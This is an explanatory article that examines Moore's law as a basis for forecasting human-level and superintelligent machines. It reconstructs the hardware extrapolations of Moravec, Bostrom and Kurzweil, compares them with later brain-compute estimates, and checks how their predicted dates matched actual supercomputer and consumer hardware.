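# Moore's law as an argument for superintelligence, and the objection that it assumes technology can achieve any goal

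## What is Moore's law, and how did it become an argument about machine intelligence?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up computer circuits. The law is an empirical trend in one industry, not a law of nature, and is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who described an early version of it in 1965. Since the 1980s, writers including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have used the trend to predict when machines will match human intelligence and when they will become superintelligent, that is, far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Their method, called hardware extrapolation, is to extend the curve of computing power, or of its price, and find the year when it meets some estimate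 of what a human brain does.

Sceptics of these forecasts object that making a computer faster does not make it more intelligent, and that the forecasters assume technology can achieve any goal. Other critics do expect superintelligent machines, but think the growth of hardware is the wrong reason to expect them. Knowing what Moore found makes both objections easier to judge, because many of the forecasts rest on something he did not claim.

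### What Moore observed

In 1965 Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon containing many electronic components, was only a few years old. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) pointed out that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because the cost of the silicon and packaging is spread over more of them. Past a certain number, though, more of the finished chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. So at any given date, there is a number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. Ten more years at that pace would bring it to 65,000.

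Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law. He was fairly sure the trend would hold in the short term but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". His article describes uses in home computers, automatic controls for cars, telephone switching and radar, but does not mention thinking machines.

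The trend held for a decade. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Those two factors multiply to 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. This had contributed more than either of the other causes, but he thought designers could get at most another factor of four from it. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given about nine doublings in those sixteen years instead of sixteen. Moore therefore expected the pace to fall to one doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

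Doubling every two years became the standard version of the law. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject still gives it, adding that the doubling comes at minimal extra cost. Someone who had kept extending the 1965 trend of yearly doubling would, after ten years at the lower rate, have overestimated the number of components on a chip by a factor of 32.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. With a doubling time of two years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, in one year and 2^5, or 32, in ten. Modest differences in the doubling time eventually produce very large differences in the result.

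| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 1,024× | about 10 years |
| 18 months | 1.59× | about 100× | about 15 years |
| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× | about 20 years |

The last column explains much of the method's appeal. If a forecaster is wrong by a factor of a thousand about how much computing power a mind needs, the predicted date moves by only ten to twenty years. A very rough estimate of the brain's computing power therefore still seems to give a usable forecast, but only while the doubling continues.

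The 18-month doubling time often quoted as Moore's law comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House. He reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double about every 18 months because chips would have both more and faster transistors. Moore's own prediction was about the number of components on a chip. For decades the difference rarely mattered, because performance and component counts rose together.

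### Four quantities under one name

In arguments about machine intelligence, Moore's law usually refers to growth in computing power rather than to transistors. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described it in the main text as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, but admitted in a note that it is "not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says". He noted that engineers might one day increase computing power by some means other than shrinking transistors, and proposed keeping the name for the hypothesis that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar grows exponentially. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise took the law to mean that computing resources double every year and a half.

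Bostrom's restatement is reasonable for his purpose, but it is a different claim from Moore's and needs its own evidence. People apply the name "Moore's law" to four quantities, which grow at different rates.

Strictly, Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, commonly measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. Extra transistors add speed only if designers can use, power and cool them, which became much harder in the mid-2000s. The specialised chips that AI developers use have still kept getting faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers data-centre chips from the largest supplier from the mid-2000s to 2025, reports that speed doubled every 1.44 years for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and every 1.69 years for the more precise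 32-bit numbers. Memory has grown more slowly.

Computing power per dollar determines how large a machine someone can afford to build, which is why Bostrom was interested in it. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that for AI chips it has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The data cover only twelve quarters, and Epoch AI weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so Nvidia's expensive products dominate the average. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics chips found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the chips used in machine learning, both slightly slower than Moore's two years.

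Total computing power in use has grown fastest of all, because it also depends on how many chips people buy. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. By another Epoch AI estimate, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 from buyers spending more money. This split is only rough, since the two series cover slightly different periods. Much of the growth in total computing power therefore comes from rising investment, which could stop, and Moore's observation gives no reason to expect it to continue.

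### From chips to minds

People were using growth curves to predict the future of the mind before there were computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give the American historian Henry Adams as an early example. In 1904 Adams inferred a general "Law of Acceleration" for technology from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of an approaching "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

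A separate argument, which does not depend on a growth curve, dates from 1965, the year of Moore's article. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. His argument covers what would happen once such a machine existed. Good did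 not predict when that would be, and hardware forecasters set out to estimate a date.

Moore's law became an argument about machine intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming, though he was more certain that it would arrive than of how it would be achieved. According to Fisher and Severini, the steady growth of computer hardware did much to turn this idea into a movement, and both Vinge and Kurzweil used Moore's law as a model for technology in general. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, but argued that new technologies replace old ones in a way that keeps overall progress exponential. He called this the law of accelerating returns and came to apply it to the whole history of the universe. Bostrom was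 more careful. In later work he named two conditions for a radical transformation of humanity, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both were likely but not certain.

### Three schools that do not agree

By 2007, "the singularity" had come to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these meanings into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supports his work. For each school, he gave a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

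Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technological change leads to faster change, so people who judge the future by what they have seen in their own lifetimes underestimate how much will change. The strong version adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

The core claim of Vinge's school, called the event horizon, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself, and that the result will differ in kind from anything new gadgets could bring. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what follows. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you have to play chess as well as it does, and to predict everything a superhuman mind does, you would have to be as intelligent as that mind.

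The intelligence-explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, starts from the idea that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn increase intelligence, the result is a feedback loop. In the strong version of the argument, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and machines quickly reach superintelligence before they run into physical limits. This growth need not follow a smooth exponential curve.

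Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 made by extrapolating Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can make such a forecast. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast progress is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research. Though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, these two views also conflict with each other, because a rapid climb to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear.

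Only one school therefore relies on extrapolating from hardware. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, suspected that AI is "primarily a software problem" that will require new insight, and that Moore's law will not solve it. Showing that a hardware forecast is worthless does not refute Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

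Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. It might be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

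The definition leaves "smarter" unexplained. The most widely used attempt to explain it for machines as well as people comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. IQ was no use to them, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, and machines may differ from people and from one another by enormous factors. They looked instead for what psychologists' definitions have in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts. It sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations together with a number, the reward, which indicates how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

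Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

In the formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler environments have shorter programs, so they count for more in the sum.

That weighting is contentious. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the formula. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares several rival definitions and notes that Legg and Hutter had collected more than seventy. The informal definition is enough for most purposes. It doesn't mention operations per second, so faster hardware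 makes a machine more intelligent only if the machine achieves more with it.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case that runs from Moore's law to a superintelligence that solves our problems comes down to five premises.

1. Hardware growth continues: computing power keeps growing exponentially for long enough to reach the levels in question.
2. Researchers can estimate the brain's computing power, in operations per second.
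3. Engineers can make a machine with that much computing power as intelligent as a brain.
4. Further growth in computing power makes such a machine superintelligent.
5. The superintelligence achieves what we want.

Few writers accept all five premises. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and spent much of his paper on the software that a computer as powerful as a brain would need. Hutter reported the first three premises as the belief behind the optimism of his day, namely that a single computer would have the raw power of a human brain within 20 to 30 years and that software would not lag far behind. But popular versions often don't separate the five, and people become more confident in the later premises than they should because the first had an impressive record for a long time. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, supposing the ones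 before it are true, should give all five together about one chance in three.

The premise about further growth is also ambiguous between faster thinking and better thinking. A machine that thinks like a person, only a thousand times faster, does not obviously have better thoughts. More hardware clearly provides speed, but whether it also improves the thoughts depends on how intelligence grows, which a curve of chip performance doesn't show.

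Good's "last invention" argument already includes the claim that superintelligence achieves what we want, along with a proviso about control. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't make this claim true, because the definition ranks agents by how well they do, and an environment may limit how well any agent can do. In a game Legg and Hutter use as an example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, even the most intelligent player can do no better than guess one head every time, which wins half the time.

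## How were dates for human-level machines calculated from hardware?

To turn a growth curve into a date, a forecaster needs four numbers: how many operations a second a brain performs, how many a machine performs now, how long machines take to double in power, and how much a brain-sized machine may cost before anyone would use it. If a brain performs *B* operations a second and today's machine at the chosen price performs *C*, the machine must double log₂(*B*/*C*) times to catch up. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, counts doublings: log₂ 8 is 3, because three doublings turn 1 into 8. With a doubling time of *T* years, the forecast is

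date = starting year + *T* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil each published a version of this calculation. It gives a date for hardware only, so each also had to explain where the software would come from.

### Moravec and the retina

Moravec worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University. To convert brain tissue into computing power, he looked for a job that both brains and computers do, and chose the first stage of seeing. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement before it passes signals to the brain, and robot-vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows, counting in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

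1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations a second.

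The last step matters most, and Moravec changed how he did it. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) explains that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a factor of 1,000, which would have given 10^12. Scaling by volume instead of neuron count thus raises the answer a hundredfold, even if the rest of the brain does the same kind of work as the retina.

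Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure instead depends on very efficient software, which nobody had written, to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal, so the estimate fits the result if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess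 with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible.

The chess comparison is a weak check on Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than Moravec thought, that efficiency would have to be one part in 3,000, which is no easier to rule out. By Moravec's own estimates, efficiency at some tasks is far lower. He put human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of the power he attributed to the brain.

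The date depended on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 10^14 instructions per second (100 million MIPS), and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would spend so much on imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, which was 26.6 doublings short of 100 million. Computers at that price would reach the target in about 2017 if power doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or in about 2030 if it doubled every 18 months. He based his own forecast on a graph of 150 machines built since 1900, and expected suitable computers in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers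 before 2030.

### Why the software was supposed to follow

Moravec had to explain why a machine with a brain's computing power would come to behave like a brain. He argued that AI had always improved as fast as researchers got better hardware. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

Robot vision was his main evidence. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches with 10, and follow a road with 100. He thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Programs that read printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after they passed 100.

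Moravec also used this to explain why AI had disappointed for so long. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers grew a hundred-thousand-fold, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. Researchers who had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program began doubling every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and over the same period computers became able to recognise speech and drive across the country. On this account, thirty years of slow progress is weak evidence about what AI could do with adequate hardware.

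The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is a correlation, because programs were changing as well as computers. Moravec himself described programmers moving from writing every rule by hand to letting programs learn from examples. He also credited the rise of chess programs to "a handful of good ideas" along with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. In the 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, Moravec's numbers could all be correct and still not predict when intelligent machines will arrive.

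Moravec's estimates changed considerably over time. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed 10^12 operations a second and thought a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build such a machine in about ten years. In his 1988 book, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 his target was ten times the power at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times more computing per dollar, yet the date hardly changed. He explained that computing costs had begun to fall faster. A forecaster who always uses the latest doubling time can revise the hardware requirement greatly without moving the date much, but the forecast then depends on that doubling time lasting for decades.

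### Bostrom's range

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure. For the upper figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each (the connections between neurons), by 100 signals a second through each synapse, and by 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The calculation assumes that every signal matters. Bostrom thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together only to make a signal detectable above the noise.

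Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. His lower figure for human-level computing power was about 6 doublings away, and his upper figure about 16. He estimated that computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each range assumes that power doubles every 12 months, and the later year every 18. AI researchers might have to wait up to a decade longer for machines that powerful. Bostrom did not trust Moore's law beyond 2012, so he had much less ground for the dates for the upper figure, which all fall after that year, than for the dates for the lower one.

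Unlike Moravec, Bostrom did not expect software to follow from hardware. He proposed to copy the brain's general principles instead of programming intelligence directly. Besides hardware, this required sensory input, learning rules, and a suitable starting structure for the network. Cameras and microphones could supply the input. He thought the brain probably used very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that scientists were close to knowing them. He had doubts about backpropagation, the method that now trains large AI models by working backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well".

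Bostrom was more worried about the brain's starting structure, because researchers would have an enormous amount to copy if each mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring. But he cited evidence against this. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. The outer layer of the brain also looks much the same across regions, and even across species. He concluded that much of the brain's specialisation comes from experience, and that neuroscientists might therefore need to discover relatively little.

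Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that this would take about fifteen years, or until 2012. The number isn't based on a growth curve, but the date for human-level AI depends on it as much as on the hardware. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI. Like Good, he expected AIs to help build better AIs, and he added that one machine could copy skills from another without repeating the training. Even with no further progress in software, hardware upgrades would double the machine's speed of thought every 18 months. He called a mind that is merely much faster than ours a weak superintelligence.

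Bostrom updated the calculation in later postscripts. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, which passed his lower figure. But simulating a whole brain in the detail that a Swiss project with IBM planned for brain tissue would need about 2 × 10^19 a second, two hundred times his original upper figure. In 2008 he added that he had only set out a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by then below 50 per cent.

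### Kurzweil's law and his dates

In a paper presented at a NASA-organised symposium in 1993, Vinge forecast an impending singularity caused mainly by "entities with greater than human intelligence", according to Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil argued more broadly that technology as a whole advances at an accelerating rate. Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces better methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. As the process becomes more productive, people also put more resources into it, which speeds it up again. Kurzweil counted five successive methods of computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019.

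He also gave the law a mathematical form. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. In a second version, total spending *N* on computers also grows exponentially, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*. These equations produce a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil wrote down as the solution actually simplifies to something slower, an exponential of time squared, but his equations do support the stronger claim.)

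In Kurzweil's model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much engineers already know. He thought his assumptions were conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the equations no longer produce his growth curve.

To fit the model to history, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. His fitted curve was

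calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. His curve reaches that level in 2023 and 2 × 10^26, enough for ten billion brains, in 2049. The assumption that growth keeps accelerating affects later dates more. If growth had stayed at the curve's rate for 2000, a doubling about every 1.2 years, the dates would be 2028 and 2068.

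Four years later, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, supported a lower estimate with several calculations like Moravec's. One used software that locates sounds as well as people do. The software needed 10^11 calculations a second, and the corresponding brain regions contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, led to an estimate of 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He gave a much higher figure, 10^19, for copying a particular person's mind, because that might require simulating the parts of each neuron.

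Kurzweil's curve showed a $1,000 computer reaching 10^16 calculations a second by 2025. He moved the date forward to about 2020, reasoning that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could supply that power sooner. He said that hardware as powerful as the brain was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to take about a decade longer. Researchers would obtain it by reverse-engineering the brain, which he thought manageable because the genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He argued that the brain's initial design cannot be more complicated than that, even though the finished brain contains far more information.

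Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, fits his estimates of hardware by about 2020 and software a decade later. He first gave that date in 1999 for a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges can't tell it from a human in a text conversation. The decade for software is a judgement about brain research and can't be derived from the hardware trend.

His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a different calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs its first steps. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second, and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing. That spending would add 10^26 calculations a second of capacity each year, about what ten billion brains perform on Kurzweil's estimate. Yet he placed the singularity later than the 2030s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as expecting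 people by 2045 to multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. The billion probably comes from a similar calculation. Once $1,000 buys the power of all human brains, which Kurzweil expected by about 2050, a trillion dollars a year buys a billion times as much.

AI Impacts describes the choice of a billionfold increase as a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. The hardware trend alone doesn't establish that threshold. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still gives the dates 2029 and 2045, but he now expects our minds to be extended "many millions-fold" by 2045, considerably less than the earlier billionfold figure.

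### How much computing does a brain do?

All three forecasters worked from a few rough figures. The most thorough later review is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who consulted more than thirty experts. Carlsmith considered four methods of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do every mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

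Carlsmith relied most on modelling the brain's mechanisms, and arrived at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Like Bostrom, he multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate, but he thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, where Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second and Kurzweil 200. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses each second, and he allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal. The top of his range matches Bostrom's upper figure mainly because he allowed more FLOP per signal, which offsets the lower firing rate.

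Moravec's approach, scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, produces a much wider range of estimates. Carlsmith objected that the retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changing light. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The whole brain equals between 10^3 and 10^6 retinas, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith put little weight on the higher range because those networks may use far more computation than is needed to do what the retina does.

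A third approach estimates an upper limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer that works like ours and runs on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may not compute in that way, so its abilities could require more. A fourth approach compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. One such comparison suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith did not examine these comparisons in detail.

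The estimates differ so much because neuroscientists do not know which details of the brain matter for thinking. They cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in a living, behaving animal, and often do not know what task a group of cells is performing. The brain may also use more computation than a machine would need to do the same tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build such a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

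### How far an error moves the date

If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of *k*, the date given by the formula shifts by *T* × log₂ *k* years. With a two-year doubling time, a thousandfold error shifts it by 20 years. Kurzweil concluded that estimates wrong by orders of magnitude shift the prediction by "a relatively small number of years". The table applies the formula to the supercomputer Bostrom started from, to give the year in which the world's fastest machine would reach each level.

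| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10^15 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 |
| 10^17 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10^21 | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |

Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of ten thousand, the date moves by 13 years at the fastest doubling time and 27 at the slowest. Kurzweil was right about the arithmetic. The doubling time matters about as much as the brain estimate, and its effect grows the more hardware has to improve. Lengthening it from 12 to 24 months delays the date by less than three years for a brain of 10^13 and by sixteen years for one of 10^17.

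The date also depends on the assumed price of the machine, which gets less attention than the other assumptions. Bostrom and Moravec both estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 operations per second, yet Bostrom's date for that was 2004 to 2008 and Moravec's was the 2020s. Most of that gap comes from price. Bostrom's calculation used the best supercomputer in the world, and he mentions one on order for $94 million. Moravec wanted the same power for $1,000. The difference is a factor of 94,000, or more than sixteen doublings, which take about 25 years at 18 months each. Choosing between these dates means deciding whether such a machine becomes important when a government can afford one or when a household can. That is an economic question, and the answer moves the date as much as a large error about the brain would.

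A higher estimate of the brain's computing power delays the date by a decade or two if hardware growth continues, but if growth stops too early, machines never reach the required level. The formula also doesn't limit errors in estimates of how long the software would take, such as Bostrom's fifteen years or Kurzweil's decade, because nobody had a doubling time for the understanding of intelligence.

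The calculations also leave out most of the computation needed to create the software. They count the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but modern AI systems first have to learn, and Carlsmith points out that training a system means running it a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go in training. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he imagined factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would do the learning and then copy the results into every robot. If a robot's brain needs 10^14 operations a second, such a factory needs 10^17 before it can produce the first trained robot.

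## Did the hardware forecasts come true?

Each hardware forecast covers both when computers will reach a certain speed and what they will be able to do at that speed. Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds on time or early, but they did not have human-level intelligence. Some twenty years later, in late 2026, people still disagree about whether any machine has it.

### When the hardware arrived

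The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The test counts operations on 64-bit numbers, a different unit from those the forecasters used. Moravec counted instructions, many of which do less work than one 64-bit operation. Bostrom and Kurzweil counted "operations" and "calculations" without saying how precise these had to be. Neural networks can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips handle several times faster. If the units differ by a factor of ten, the date when a supercomputer reaches a forecast speed moves by about four years.

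| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | supercomputer | 2010 | 2002 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | by 2025, on 16-bit numbers |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2020–2025 | not reached by 2025 |

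Bostrom's forecast was the most accurate. Summit, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, reached 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second in June 2018. That was about 16 doublings above the machine he had started from in December 1997, or one every 15 months, halfway between the 12- and 18-month doubling times he had assumed. The trend also continued for years after 2012, though he had not trusted it beyond then.

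Supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second earlier than Moravec predicted in 1988. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and by 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L was more than ten times that fast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), credits Moravec with being almost exactly right, but he says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

Forecasts about cheap hardware have a more mixed record. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $999. According to its specifications, it performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more than 10^14 on 16-bit ones. Moravec's forecast was therefore about right, if one ignores the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 was too high. The card's 32-bit speed is about 1/180 of that, and even Nvidia's highest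 figure, 1.8 × 10^15 for 4-bit numbers, is less than a fifth of what he predicted.

### What the machines could do

By Moravec's estimate, Blue Gene/L had the power of a human brain in 2005, but nobody had a program that could make it behave like one. Bostrom had allowed another decade for AI researchers to get such machines, but human-level AI did not arrive in that decade either, and the time he guessed the software would take ended in 2012. In 2022 Alexander pointed to a Japanese supercomputer running at 10^17 operations a second, ten times what he thought a human-level AI would need, and asked, "So why don't we have AI yet?"

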